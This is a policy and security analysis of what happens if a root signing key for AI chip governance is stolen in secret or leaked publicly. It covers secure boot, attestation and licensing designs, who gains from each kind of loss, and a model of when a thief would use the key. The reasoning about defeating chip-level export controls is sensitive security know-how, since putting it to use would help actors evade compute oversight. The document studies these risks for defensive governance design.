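# Silent theft versus public leakage of an AI chip governance root key

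## What the root key controls and the two ways it can be lost

An AI chip governance root key is a private cryptographic key that the rules built into an AI chip depend on. AI chips, or accelerators, are the processors that train and run large AI models. Nvidia, the best-known supplier, sells them as graphics processing units (GPUs). The United States restricts exports of AI chips to China, but smugglers evade the restrictions. Researchers and lawmakers have therefore proposed that the chips themselves help with enforcement. For example, a chip might prove where it is, report which software it runs, or stop running once a regulator's permission expires.

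These proposals rest on digital signatures, which use a key with two halves. The private half is used to sign files, and the public half can only be used to check those signatures. A chip that stores the public half can check its manufacturer's files without a network connection or a list of approved files. But anyone who copies the private half can produce signatures that no signature check can distinguish from the owner's.

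The owner can lose the key in two ways. A state intelligence service can copy it and keep the theft secret, or the key can end up on the internet, where anyone can use it. The consequences of either depend on what the chip does with the key, starting at power-on.

### How a governed chip starts

Secure boot is the process by which a chip checks its firmware, the low-level software that operates it, before running it. When the chip starts, it runs a small program in read-only memory, which nobody can alter after manufacture. This program fetches the firmware and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. It then checks the manufacturer's signature on that hash using a public key stored permanently in the chip, either in the read-only memory or in fuses, which are memory elements that can't be changed back once written. To save space, many chips store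 only a hash of the public key. The full key then comes with the firmware, and the chip checks it against the stored hash. If the signature is valid, the firmware runs. Otherwise, the chip stops. The private key that matches this public key is the firmware root key.

The first piece of firmware usually checks a second, larger piece in the same way, and so on up a chain. In a firmware-based scheme, the governance rules, such as a licence requirement, are in one of the later pieces. The permanent silicon only checks who signed the firmware and contains none of these rules.

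Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the widely used H100, and its successor Blackwell show the arrangement in a shipped product. Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* gives the sequence:

1. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a small dedicated processor inside the GPU, starts from its read-only memory as soon as power arrives, independently of the host computer.
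2. The driver on the host waits until the FSP has finished its own secure boot.
3. The driver sends the FSP a message with the memory address of the next firmware stage, a 384-bit hash, an RSA public key of about 3,000 bits and a signature.
4. The FSP verifies the signature and starts that stage, which in turn authenticates and loads the large program that manages the GPU.

The public key in step 3 comes from outside the chip. This is safe only if the FSP compares the key with a value it already holds; otherwise an attacker could supply their own. The kernel documentation does not give the location of that value. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) pieced together the H100's security design from patents, talks, forum posts and experiments, because only the kernel driver is open source. They speculate that the public key for a neighbouring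 security processor is stored in the hardware or in one-time-programmable memory (fuses).

Some boards also have a separate Microchip controller that serves as an external root of trust. Gu and colleagues report that both this controller and the FSP's read-only program authenticate the FSP's firmware. The host's driver supplies the later stages, and for these they describe a check by the FSP alone. A forger altering only the later stages, where a licensing rule would most naturally go, might therefore have to pass only one check. It is not clear from either account whether Nvidia uses one signing key for all of this or several.

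### Why the anti-rollback counter does not stop a key thief

The firmware signature that secure boot checks does not expire. If the manufacturer signs version 5 of its firmware and later finds a hole in it, version 5 still passes secure boot, and an owner who wants to escape the rules can reinstall it. Chips guard against this with an anti-rollback counter, a number that can only rise. The signature covers each release's version number, and the chip rejects any release whose number is below the counter. Once an owner has installed version 6 and raised the counter to 6, version 5 no longer starts on that chip.

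A governance scheme delivered by update needs the counter from the first day. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, notes that an owner could otherwise go back to genuine firmware from before the rules existed. Petrie wants chips to prove that the counter has advanced, because a chip with the new firmware and the old counter value can still return to the earlier firmware.

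The signature check and version counter don't stop someone who holds the firmware root key. The version number is a field in the signed file, so the key holder can set it to any value. If the counter is at 6, they can label modified firmware 6 or higher and sign it, and the chip will accept it. If the design lets firmware raise the counter, they could also set it to its maximum, and that chip would then reject every genuine release with a lower version number.

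### Attestation

Attestation lets people outside the chip check which firmware it is running, which secure boot alone does not. The chip computes a hash of its firmware, a step called measurement, then puts the hash in a report and signs it. A verifier, which may be a customer, the manufacturer or a regulator, compares this hash with the published hash of an approved version, called the reference value.

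On the H100, as Gu and colleagues describe it, the factory burns a unique identity key into each chip's fuses. At start-up, the chip derives a second key, the attestation key, and signs it with the identity key. The verifier then checks a chain of five certificates (root, model, provisioner, device identity and attestation), which are signed statements that each authenticate the key below. It uses its own copy of the root certificate instead of the one the driver supplies, so a tampered driver cannot substitute a different root. It also checks with an online Nvidia service that every certificate in the chain is still valid. After these checks, it requests the chip's report, compares the 64 measurement records in it with reference values that Nvidia signs under a separate certificate chain, and rejects the chip if any record does not match.

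This makes attestation partly independent of the firmware root key. Firmware signed by a thief passes secure boot, but an accurate measurement of it produces a hash that isn't on any reference list. However, firmware that runs early enough in the boot chain may be able to influence the report, and how a verifier could recognise a false report is a separate question. Attestation also doesn't help if a chip's owner never submits a report.

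### Three keys and what the loss of each one means

Three private keys matter in a full licensing regime. How hard each one is to replace depends largely on where its matching public key is stored.

| Key | Holder | What it signs | Where the public half sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware root key | Manufacturer | Firmware | Read-only memory or fuses in the chip |
| Identity root key | Manufacturer | Certificates that vouch for genuine chips | The verifier's own copy of the root certificate |
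| Licence key | Regulator | Permissions for a chip to run | The signed firmware, in Petrie's design |

Petrie's design is the clearest worked example of the third. It is a minimal version of offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it has unused permission from a regulator. Petrie calls it an opinionated best guess, not an authoritative specification. A licence is a small signed file that names one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. Petrie's sample licence grants 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for such a chip. After secure boot, the firmware looks for a licence and checks that it names this chip, that its number is higher than any already used, that its allowance is reasonable, and that its signature is valid under the regulator's public key. The firmware then records the licence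 as used, counts down the cycles, and halts at zero unless it finds another licence.

Anyone with the regulator's private key can write such licences for any chip. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two thirds, so that one lost key is not enough to forge a licence. If the key is lost anyway, the repair is fairly clean because the regulator's public key is part of the firmware file. The manufacturer can sign a new release containing a new public key, and once owners install it and raise the counter, the forged licences no longer work on their chips.

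That repair works only on chips whose owners install it. Normally the regulator has leverage over every owner because licences expire and must be renewed. An owner with a supply of forged licences doesn't need renewals and can stay on the old firmware indefinitely. Petrie proposes encouraging updates through warranties and favourable treatment in later export applications, which may persuade a cloud company but is unlikely to persuade a smuggler.

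The repair also depends on where the designer put the key. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes another of Petrie's proposals, which spreads some 10,000 small licence-checking circuits across the chip, each with the public key in read-only memory. This makes the circuits harder to bypass with altered firmware, but it also means that no firmware update can give them a new key, so the licence key is as permanent as a firmware root key.

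The identity root key, by contrast, lets a forger certify chips that do not exist, or certify software as a genuine chip so that hardware moved elsewhere still appears to be present. It does not let anyone run altered firmware on a real chip. Replacing the key mostly involves changes outside the chip. On the H100, the driver supplies the three upper certificates and the chip supplies only the lower two, so Nvidia could in principle reissue the upper ones under a new root and give every verifier a new root certificate, provided that the keys further down were safe. Only Nvidia could do this. Nvidia (2025) states that its external root-of-trust controllers support only its own attestation certificates, so a government that distrusts Nvidia's root cannot substitute another on those controllers.

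The firmware root key is the worst of the three to lose. Its holder can sign firmware that skips the licence check or contains a different regulator's key, so losing it also defeats the licence key in Petrie's main design. Losing the licence key does not compromise the firmware root key. The manufacturer cannot repair the damage with an ordinary update, because the chip would go on accepting the thief's updates as well. Before sale, the chip must have been given a way to revoke the old key and the public half of a spare key. A chip without both will accept the thief's signature for as long as it works.

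### What Nvidia has published about key revocation

The most direct public statement about replacing keys is in Nvidia's product brief for the H100 NVL, which Petrie quotes. It lists "code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation" among the functions of the Microchip controller that checks the GPU's firmware before it starts. So at least one key in that chain can be replaced in some way. The phrase does not specify how many spare keys exist, what triggers a switch, or whether the feature extends beyond this external controller to the FSP inside the GPU, which has its own check. The kernel documentation on the FSP, which also covers Blackwell, mentions neither revocation nor spare keys.

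The online service that verifiers consult withdraws certificates. This affects whether a verifier accepts a chip's report, but not which firmware the chip will start.

This is a serious gap in the public record for a governance regime. A regulator that relied on Hopper or Blackwell chips would want to know, before the firmware root key is lost, whether it can be replaced in chips already sold. Nvidia may well have a good answer, but these documents do not contain it.

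### Silent theft, public leakage and the cases in between

The ways of losing a key differ in how many parties hold it and who knows that it is lost. In silent theft, one party has copied the key and the rightful holder does not know. In public leakage, anyone can obtain the key and its exposure is common knowledge. The number of parties holding the key determines who can forge, and therefore who benefits. Whether anybody starts a repair depends on who knows about the loss.

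Real losses can fall between silent theft and public leakage. A manufacturer may discover the break-in while the thief is still the only outsider with a copy of the key. A key can also sit unnoticed for years in a public code archive or in the files of a shipped product, where anyone could find it. Thieves may sell a key to a handful of buyers. If an intelligence service steals the key, a second service may learn of the theft and have its own reasons to stay silent, so others may know about the theft even when the victim doesn't. Perhaps the most awkward case is a manufacturer that finds an intruder on its signing system and cannot establish whether the key was stolen.

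Petrie raises a case that doesn't fit the two questions well. An employee of the manufacturer might sign one altered firmware version, or slip a backdoor into a genuine one, without the key leaving its owner. Every chip would accept the forged file. A thief with a copied key could get around the anti-rollback counter by signing another file, but the counter is of some use here because the insider's file has a fixed version number. The manufacturer can raise the counter past that number on any chip whose owner cooperates, unless the insider chose the highest number available.

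Silent theft can also become public leakage, because an intelligence service that has stolen a key can publish it or lose it in turn. The reverse cannot happen, since no one can make a published key secret again.

### Where things stood in December 2026

No licensing regime like Petrie's is in operation. In April 2026, Ansari listed on-chip metering of computation among the mechanisms that still need research and noted that no functional prototypes existed. Ansari cited an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and widespread deployment another four years.

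Proof of location is much closer to law. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, calls location verification a key proposal for strengthening export enforcement. It is also the core of the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, and *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote on it that week. The defence bill includes the Chip Security Act and two companion bills, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). One of these, the AI Overwatch Act, aims to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

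The Chip Security Act would require far less than offline licensing, at least in the version that Representative Huizenga of Michigan offered in June as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require exported AI chips to carry a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has illegally diverted them. On-site audits, ping-based location checks and "attestations" would all count. An attestation here is a company's statement that it can account for its chips, not a report signed by the chip. The amendment also states that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware.

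Such a regime would have no licence key to lose. The other two keys would still matter if the department chose pings, because a chip's reply is useful only if a certified identity shows which chip sent it and unaltered firmware produced it. An in-person audit depends on neither key.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026), whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Act in March over its "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that rushed mandates could undermine trust in American chips. In November, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could implement the measures, though never in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relayed his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond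 to the magazine's request for confirmation. This dispute is about whether chips can report their location. Even if Foster is right that they can, it remains unclear how well the scheme would survive the loss of a signing key.

The technical literature on these chips offers little evidence about whether anyone has already lost such a key. Petrie treats the theft of a manufacturer's or regulator's key as a hypothetical. Gu and colleagues found information leaks around the H100's encrypted channels in their experiments, but they describe no compromised root key. Neither they nor Petrie set out to look for one. A published accelerator root key would probably have drawn wide attention, but the literature would look the same if a thief had stolen a key and kept it secret.

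## Who gains in each case, reasoned from threat models

No theft of an AI chip root key has been documented, so the best guide to who would gain is the threat models that designers of governance schemes have published. A threat model describes the attackers a designer plans for, what they want and how much they can spend. It can show what a thief would need before a key became useful, but not how often thieves try or whether one has already succeeded.

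### Three uses of a stolen key

A thief can use the key to free chips from the governance rules, appear compliant while breaking them, or attack chips that belong to someone else. Each use requires something besides the key, and that requirement largely determines who gains.

A leaked key is most useful to those who already have many chips they are not allowed to run. Neither the firmware root key nor the licence key produces any computing power, so someone who has the key but no governed chips gains nothing by unlocking chips. Someone with 50,000 locked chips would gain 50,000 working ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a price of $30,000 per H100 in a cost estimate, which would make those chips worth $1.5 billion.

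The chips must also have a licence check to remove. The accelerators smuggled into China so far have none, so publishing Nvidia's firmware root key today would free very few of them. The number would grow with each year that a licensing regime ran and locked chips were diverted.

The firmware root key and the licence key differ in how easily a thief can share the benefit. An altered firmware file, once signed, should work on every chip that trusts the key and runs that firmware, and anyone who receives the file can copy it. A licence works on only one chip, so a thief can sell licences one at a time and keep the key. Selling licences would suit the design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), which puts thousands of licence-checking circuits on each chip. Each circuit generates a fresh random number, and a licence is valid only for that number, so customers would have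 to keep buying new ones. In one estimate, Petrie assumes 1,000 circuits per chip and two licences per circuit per day. Supplying 10,000 chips at that rate would take about 230 signatures a second, which one ordinary server can manage.

A thief can use the key to appear compliant only while the verifier still trusts it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes location checks in which trusted servers send a chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply, and the delay limits how far away it can be. The paper warns that an owner who extracts a chip's private key could load it onto a device somewhere else. A smuggler with the identity root key could skip the extraction and certify a cheap computer in the permitted country to answer in the missing chip's place. Because this stops working once the verifier learns that the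 key is lost, it depends on secrecy far more than freeing chips does.

To attack other people's chips, an attacker needs a way to deliver firmware to their machines. On the H100, this means first taking over the host computer or the channel that brings its updates. Intelligence services have the skills for this, but a reseller of smuggled GPUs probably does not. The aim could be sabotage, such as using the anti-rollback counter to lock out genuine firmware, or espionage, as when the hackers known as Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key in 2023. AI chips increasingly offer confidential computing, which keeps a customer's models and data hidden even from the cloud company running the chip. Altered firmware could remove that protection. The cloud company, or a government with power over it, would be best placed to install such firmware because the company already controls the host.

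### Gains and losses by actor

| Actor | Silent theft | Public leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Thief state | Frees its own chips, deceives verifiers and can attack others | Keeps its freed chips but loses its exclusive advantage |
| Rival states | Go on trusting a broken scheme and may suffer espionage | Can free their own chips, but face attacks from anyone |
| Smugglers and resellers | Gain only if the thief shares | Can sell locked chips as working ones |
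| Licensed chip owners | Lose protection without knowing it | Could evade limits, but lose customers' trust |
| Manufacturer | Loses control without a visible cost | Pays for repairs and may lose sales |
| Regulator | Acts on false assurances | Loses control and knows it |

Secrecy limits how many chips a state can free with a stolen key. If the chips sit in a few state data centres, a small team can install the altered firmware. But smuggled chips are more likely to belong to private companies, and if the state gives the firmware to hundreds of them, a single employee could pass it to a journalist or a foreign intelligence service. A public leak removes the need for secrecy, so the same country might free far more chips after a leak than its intelligence service could in secret.

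The number of stray chips could be large. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) concluded in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smuggling had probably reached a scale that significantly undermines American restrictions on China. Ferreira (2026), in *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, valued the trade at billions of dollars. Some buyers may not need smugglers. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified at least two Chinese-owned Nvidia customers in California. Such a company could run its chips in California under a valid licence and let users in China reach them over the internet. It would have no use for a stolen key, at least until the regulator refused to renew the licence.

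For smugglers, a leak would mostly bring a one-time gain. A locked chip that nobody can license is worth little, but after a leak its price should rise towards that of a working chip, which benefits whoever holds locked chips at the time. Anyone could then remove the lock for free, so competition between resellers would probably eliminate any extra charge for unlocking, and they would go back to making their profit by getting chips across borders.

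Rival states that rely on the chips to verify an agreement have more to fear from silent theft than from a leak. If two states agree to limit large training runs and one secretly holds the key, the other can be left keeping to the limit alone. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) use a simple game-theoretic model to analyse such agreements. They find that an agreement is stable if states detect cheating early enough to keep the cheater's chance of winning the race at 75% or less, put the chance of catastrophe without coordination at 10% or more, and value winning at no more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power. Silent theft makes early detection harder. After a leak, both states learn at about the same time that the chips' reports are unreliable, and they can fall back on inspectors.

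A silent theft could leave a regulator worse off than if it had never adopted the scheme. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) recommends that the United States license exports to some regions more flexibly when the chips have stronger security features, and that it offer chip companies better access to foreign markets in return for building those features. Chips would then go to buyers whom the regulator would otherwise have refused, and a thief could remove the restrictions on those chips too. The key therefore becomes more useful to a thief as the regulator relaxes its other controls because it trusts the security features.

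The manufacturer's costs begin when the loss becomes known. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s, about as many data-centre GPUs as Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion. This is close to a worst case for one year's shipments, since the manufacturer might not have to replace any chips if it can revoke the key. Disclosure would also disrupt licensed owners. A cloud company could use a leaked key to escape its own limits, but it has contracts, auditors and a legal address. Its customers would also want to know whether confidential computing on its chips still protected them.

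### How a stolen key changes the published threat models

The CNAS report distinguishes three settings, which O'Gara and colleagues quote in full. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they spend substantial sums but still want to avoid being caught. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend very heavily and don't care who finds out.

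Silent theft belongs almost by definition to the covert setting. A leak makes the attacker's budget much less important, because a company that would never have paid for an attack can download the key. Fear of discovery still restrains such a company. A leaked key would therefore do the least damage among owners who expect inspections and have a business to lose, and the most among openly adversarial owners, who can install altered firmware and stop answering the verifier.

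Petrie's goal for the off-switch design is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. The main attacker in this threat model is a secret, non-state project with about $1 billion, and a more ambitious version adds a state that attacks openly. At $30,000 each, 10,000 H100s would cost $300 million, so such a project could buy the chips and have about $700 million left to attack them.

Petrie's main defence is to put thousands of lock circuits on each chip. A physical attacker must defeat most of them without damaging the chip, and then do the same on the next chip. A stolen licence key removes this protection, because licences signed with it satisfy every circuit on every chip that accepts the key. Petrie recognises this and proposes three defences: requiring several parties to sign, keeping keys in hardware security modules (tamper-resistant devices that sign without releasing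 the key), and using different keys for different batches of chips.

Batches would have to be small to meet Petrie's goal. If a manufacturer divided a million chips into 20 batches, each lost key would expose 50,000 chips, five times the number that Petrie wants to protect. Keeping each batch to 10,000 chips would take 100 keys. The keys would also need to be stored separately, because a thief who got into a single vault holding them all could copy every one.

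Ansari sorts attackers into commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and nation-states. Commercial actors mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks. Non-state groups can also attack selected chips physically, such as by measuring their power use to extract secrets or disturbing their voltage to make a check fail. States can take chips apart and edit their circuits, but Ansari argues that even a state could not plausibly do this to thousands of chips one at a time. The more serious threat from states is a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture, because it affects a whole production run. A stolen firmware root key can affect chips on a similar scale, and the thief needs no access to the factory.

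Ansari accepts imperfect protection as long as breaking the rules costs commercial and non-state actors more than obeying them, and a state that attacks its own chips leaves evidence for inspectors. A public leak violates the first condition because it makes the attack nearly free for anyone who has the chips. Silent theft makes the second condition harder to meet. A chip running altered but properly signed firmware has no cut circuits or broken seals, so an inspector would have to find the change in the firmware itself.

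### When the lawful holder is the threat

A government that imports American chips may worry more about the key's rightful owner than about a thief. The company that signs a chip's firmware can add a restriction in any update, and its home government may be able to order it to do so. Ansari notes that remote disablement and location locks would concentrate control over critical infrastructure in a few chip-producing states, chiefly the United States. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI verification, inspects states with their consent and cannot switch off their reactors.

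In May 2025, the lawmakers behind the Chip Security Act said that the technology to implement it existed (Newsroom America). *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia replied that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to The National (2025), which also noted media reports that China had blocked H20 imports because of the investigation. CSIS thinks such suspicions may help competitors in countries such as France and Israel, even if their chips are no better.

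Nvidia's reply leaves open what a later update could add, because the signature that authorises a bug fix could also authorise a kill switch. For now, an owner who distrusts an update can decline it and accept the unpatched security holes, but some governance proposals would remove this choice. CNAS sketches a security module that would force users to install patches, and Petrie and colleagues suggest blocking any chip that has not been updated for, say, three months. CNAS also argues that on-chip governance needs neither secret monitoring nor back doors. An openly declared licence does differ from a hidden switch, but the difference is small for an owner whose chip has stopped because a foreign regulator would not renew its licence.

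A regulator can stop licensed chips by not signing new licences. A thief who wants to stop them has to get altered firmware onto each machine. If the licence key leaks, owners can write their own licences, and the regulator can no longer stop chips by withholding them. An importing state therefore has a defensive reason to steal the key and leave it unused, as insurance against a foreign government switching off its data centres. Such a theft would be very hard to notice, and it would do the regulator little harm unless the state used the key.

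Several proposals try to limit what a lawful holder can do. Petrie and colleagues concede that a comprehensive global regime would have "significant potential for abuse" and suggest requiring several major states to approve every rule. They add that chips that only verify claims, and never enforce rules, would give states no new coercive power. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a state's own chips issue its licences, and the other side can see each licence but cannot veto it. They also think it may be feasible to revoke the vendor's key and give the power to approve firmware to a verifier that the parties choose.

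Requiring more regulators to sign each licence makes forgery harder but makes it easier to stop the chips. Suppose nine regulators each hold a key and a licence needs six signatures. A forger must steal six keys, but four regulators can stop every governed chip by refusing to sign. A saboteur can do the same by destroying four keys and their backups. Petrie lists the destruction of keys as a separate threat, because chips would stop permanently if nobody could license them.

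### When a thief would use a secret key

A state that holds a stolen key, as insurance or for any other purpose, has to decide when to use it, because each use risks exposing the theft. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, model this choice for any secret means of exploiting an opponent's computers. Each year the holder sees how much is currently at stake, s, and either uses the resource or waits. The holder knows how the stakes vary over time but not what they will be next year. The decision also depends on four quantities:

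- **Persistence, P:** the probability that the resource will still work next year if the holder does not use it now.
- **Stealth, S:** the probability that it will still work next year if the holder does use it now.
- **Discount factor, w:** the value today of a gain of 1 a year from now.
- **Value, V:** the total that the holder can expect to gain from the resource, counting future years at a discount.

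Using the resource now is worth s + wSV, the immediate gain plus the discounted value of possibly using it again. Waiting is worth wPV. The holder should therefore act when the stakes exceed a threshold:

T = w(P − S)V

This formula follows directly from Axelrod and Iliev's equation for V, although they find the best threshold by comparing the value of each candidate. In one of their examples, a die roll sets the stakes, with w = 0.9 and P = 0.8. As stealth rises from 0.1 to 0.7, the lowest roll worth acting on falls from 3 to 1. They wrote about software vulnerabilities and similar resources, so the application of their model to signing keys below is not one of their findings.

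A stolen key should have high persistence. Axelrod and Iliev cite research in which other people rediscovered only 3–5% of browser vulnerabilities over three years. Studying a chip won't reveal its manufacturer's private key. An unused key loses its value mainly when the manufacturer replaces it, when the chips that trust it go out of use, or when someone discovers the break-in.

Stealth depends on how likely someone is to notice the key being used and whether they can then do anything about it. Both factors determine q, the probability that a year of use causes the thief to lose the key. Stealth is then S = P(1 − q). If nobody can revoke the key, q stays low even when the thief is careless.

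Now suppose that the stakes are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and that w = 0.9. For this distribution, V = (1 + T²) / (2(1 − wS)). Solving this together with the formula for T gives the following results:

| Case | P | S | Value, V | Threshold, T | Chance of use in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery usually ends the key's use | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Nobody can revoke the key | 0.95 | 0.90 | 2.67 | 0.12 | 88% |
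| Manufacturer replaces keys often | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 82% |

The thief of a revocable key waits for a year in which the stakes are above average. The thief of an irrevocable key acts in nearly nine years out of ten, because using the key sacrifices almost no future opportunities. An irrevocable key is worth about three times as much as a revocable one.

The case of frequent replacement assumes the same q, about 0.68, as the case where discovery usually ends the key's use. The thief is again impatient, this time because the key may soon be worthless anyway. But the key is worth less than in either of the other cases, so a regulator should care more about lowering V than about encouraging patience. A patient thief also makes a quiet period harder to interpret. Axelrod and Iliev warn against judging one's vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low, since an attacker may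 be saving its best resources for a crisis.

### How far to trust the model

The probabilities in the example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a root key. Within days of the original paper's publication, a post on a University of Kent blog objected that the model requires users to guess some probabilities and measure things that nobody can measure, such as the effect of an attack. This is a good reason not to take a threshold of 0.12 literally.

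The direction of the result is more robust. With P and w fixed, higher stealth lowers T for any distribution of stakes in which high-stakes years occur. The model implies that T(1 − wP) equals w(P − S) times the average amount by which the stakes exceed T, counting years with stakes below T as zero. The left side rises with T and the right side falls. Higher stealth lowers the right side, so the two sides meet at a lower T.

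The size of the effect depends on how the stakes are distributed, and it is larger with an exponential distribution than with a uniform one. An exponential distribution has many small values and a few large ones, which may be more realistic because international crises are rare and matter far more than ordinary years. With the same P and S, the thief of a revocable key would wait for stakes about 1.2 times the average and act in 30% of years. The thief of an irrevocable key would act once stakes reached about a quarter of the average, in 78% of years.

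The example leaves out punishment. A state caught using a stolen key may face sanctions or lose its supply of chips, even if the key still works. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, draws on the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell for the rule that a covert attacker holds back when the chance of detection times the cost of exposure exceeds the expected gain. If the thief of the irrevocable key expects a 50% chance of exposure, at a cost of 0.6, the threshold rises from 0.12 to about 0.36. Diplomacy can restore some of the restraint that revocation would have provided, but only against a state that has something to lose.

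Stealth also varies with how the thief uses the key. Running altered firmware in a closed data centre at home is quiet, so q may be low even for a revocable key, which reduces the difference between the two cases in the example. Shutting down a rival's data centres is obvious at once. The rival would disconnect its machines and close the route the firmware took, so stealth would be low even if nobody could revoke the key. If a thief wants to do both, a conspicuous attack may end years of quiet use.

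The model has only one attacker, and Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge that several holders of the same resource would need a fuller game-theoretic analysis. A second thief could use the key carelessly and expose it at any time. This risk lowers the key's persistence for the first thief, who then has a reason to use it sooner.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate their model with case studies but hardly test it, because they estimate stealth and persistence after the event, without measurements. They suggest that either low persistence or high stealth could explain why China conducts routine cyber espionage when little is at stake. China's halt to rare-earth exports in 2010 did not fit the model. That September, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, and China, which supplied 97% of the world's rare-earth exports, abruptly stopped exporting them. Japan released the captain within three days,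 but importers then invested in other sources, so China could not apply the same pressure again. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China acted too early, since under the model it should have waited for higher stakes.

The rare-earth case is also relevant to lawful holders of the key. A government that switched off foreign chips through its own regulator would be using a resource with high persistence and very low stealth. The government might win the immediate dispute, but importers would have a strong reason to buy chips it could not control.

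### Why a thief might publish the key

A thief who publishes a stolen key gives up a monopoly, but how much the thief loses depends on how they were using the key. Chips the thief has already unlocked stay unlocked, because their owner can ignore a revocation that arrives as an update. The thief can no longer deceive verifiers once they hear of the leak. Attacking other people's chips becomes harder wherever the owners can revoke the key. The thief's own chips also become a target for anyone else who can reach them. A state that mainly wants to run locked chips therefore loses less by publishing the key than one that uses it for espionage.

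In the terms of Axelrod and Iliev's model, the thief gains by publishing the key when the immediate benefit, plus the key's remaining value to the thief afterwards, exceeds the value of keeping it secret. This could happen if the thief learned that the manufacturer was about to replace the key, since keeping it secret would then have little value. It could also happen if private companies in the thief's country held far more locked chips than the country's intelligence service could safely unlock. Publication would also help conceal the thief's later activity, since anyone could have signed a suspicious file after that date.

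A state cut off by the regulator might publish the key in retaliation. Publication would restart its chips and discredit the whole regime. But it would also free its rivals' chips from the regulator's control, and exports of the affected chip model would probably stop. A state that still expects to receive governed chips therefore has good reason to keep the key secret.

The best-known precedent for publishing a state's secret tools began in August 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers started releasing hacking tools from the Equation Group, a team that security researchers link to the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Shadow Brokers also offered more tools at auction, but few people bid. In April 2017 they published a set that included EternalBlue, which exploits a flaw in Windows. Two destructive attacks, WannaCry in May and NotPetya in June, used EternalBlue to spread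 around the world. The US government later attributed WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to the Russian military.

The publication of EternalBlue let other states use a capability that the NSA had kept for itself, and much of the damage fell on hospitals and companies uninvolved in the dispute. Attacks using a leaked root key would spread more slowly, because an attacker would still need a way into each machine. But the key would be more useful than EternalBlue to people who wanted to unlock their own hardware.

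A root key might also be easier to sell than the Shadow Brokers' tools. A seller can prove possession without revealing the key by signing a message the buyer chooses. But the buyer cannot check how many other people have a copy, and the seller can sell it again.

The motive behind the Shadow Brokers' releases remains unclear. The group asked for money, many analysts suspected Russian intelligence, and nobody has publicly established who its members were or how they obtained the tools. The episode shows that a holder of valuable state secrets may choose to publish them, but it is weak evidence of how often a state with a stolen signing key would do the same.

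## Evidence from keys stolen in secret

Records of discovered thefts show how long each one stayed hidden and what exposed it, which threat models cannot. Three are documented in unusual detail: British and American intelligence collected the keys of mobile phone SIM cards, a Chinese hacking group obtained a Microsoft signing key, and the makers of the Stuxnet worm signed it with keys belonging to two Taiwanese hardware companies. None of these keys came from an AI chip, and they were used for quite different purposes.

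### Gemalto

A SIM card is the small chip that identifies a phone to its network. Each card has its own secret key, called a Ki, which the manufacturer burns into the chip. The network operator holds a copy, which lets the phone and the network verify each other's identity and encrypt calls. Unlike a signing key, a Ki has no public half that anyone may see, so the SIM maker has to send each operator a file with the Ki of every card it ships to that operator.

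The Intercept (2015) published secret documents from the NSA whistleblower Edward Snowden that describe how GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, collected files of SIM card keys with the NSA's help. Gemalto, then the world's largest SIM maker, was a central target. It produced about 2 billion cards a year and served some 450 operators. GCHQ searched the private messages of people at SIM makers, equipment companies and operators to find out who handled keys, then intercepted the files on their way to the operators. Many SIM makers sent the files by email or ordinary file transfer, with weak encryption or none.

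The method took little effort. In one two-week trial in early 2010, GCHQ read the email of 130 people and got nearly 8,000 keys matched to phones in ten countries. In another trial, it got 85,000 keys from six email addresses. By June it had 300,000 keys for phones in Somalia, although Somali operators were not on its list of interest, and it shared them with the NSA. The Intercept puts the total for three months of 2010 in the millions, but the thefts it lists add up to a few hundred thousand. GCHQ's automated system got no keys from Pakistani networks, which were a priority, and GCHQ guessed that those networks had begun to transfer keys more securely.

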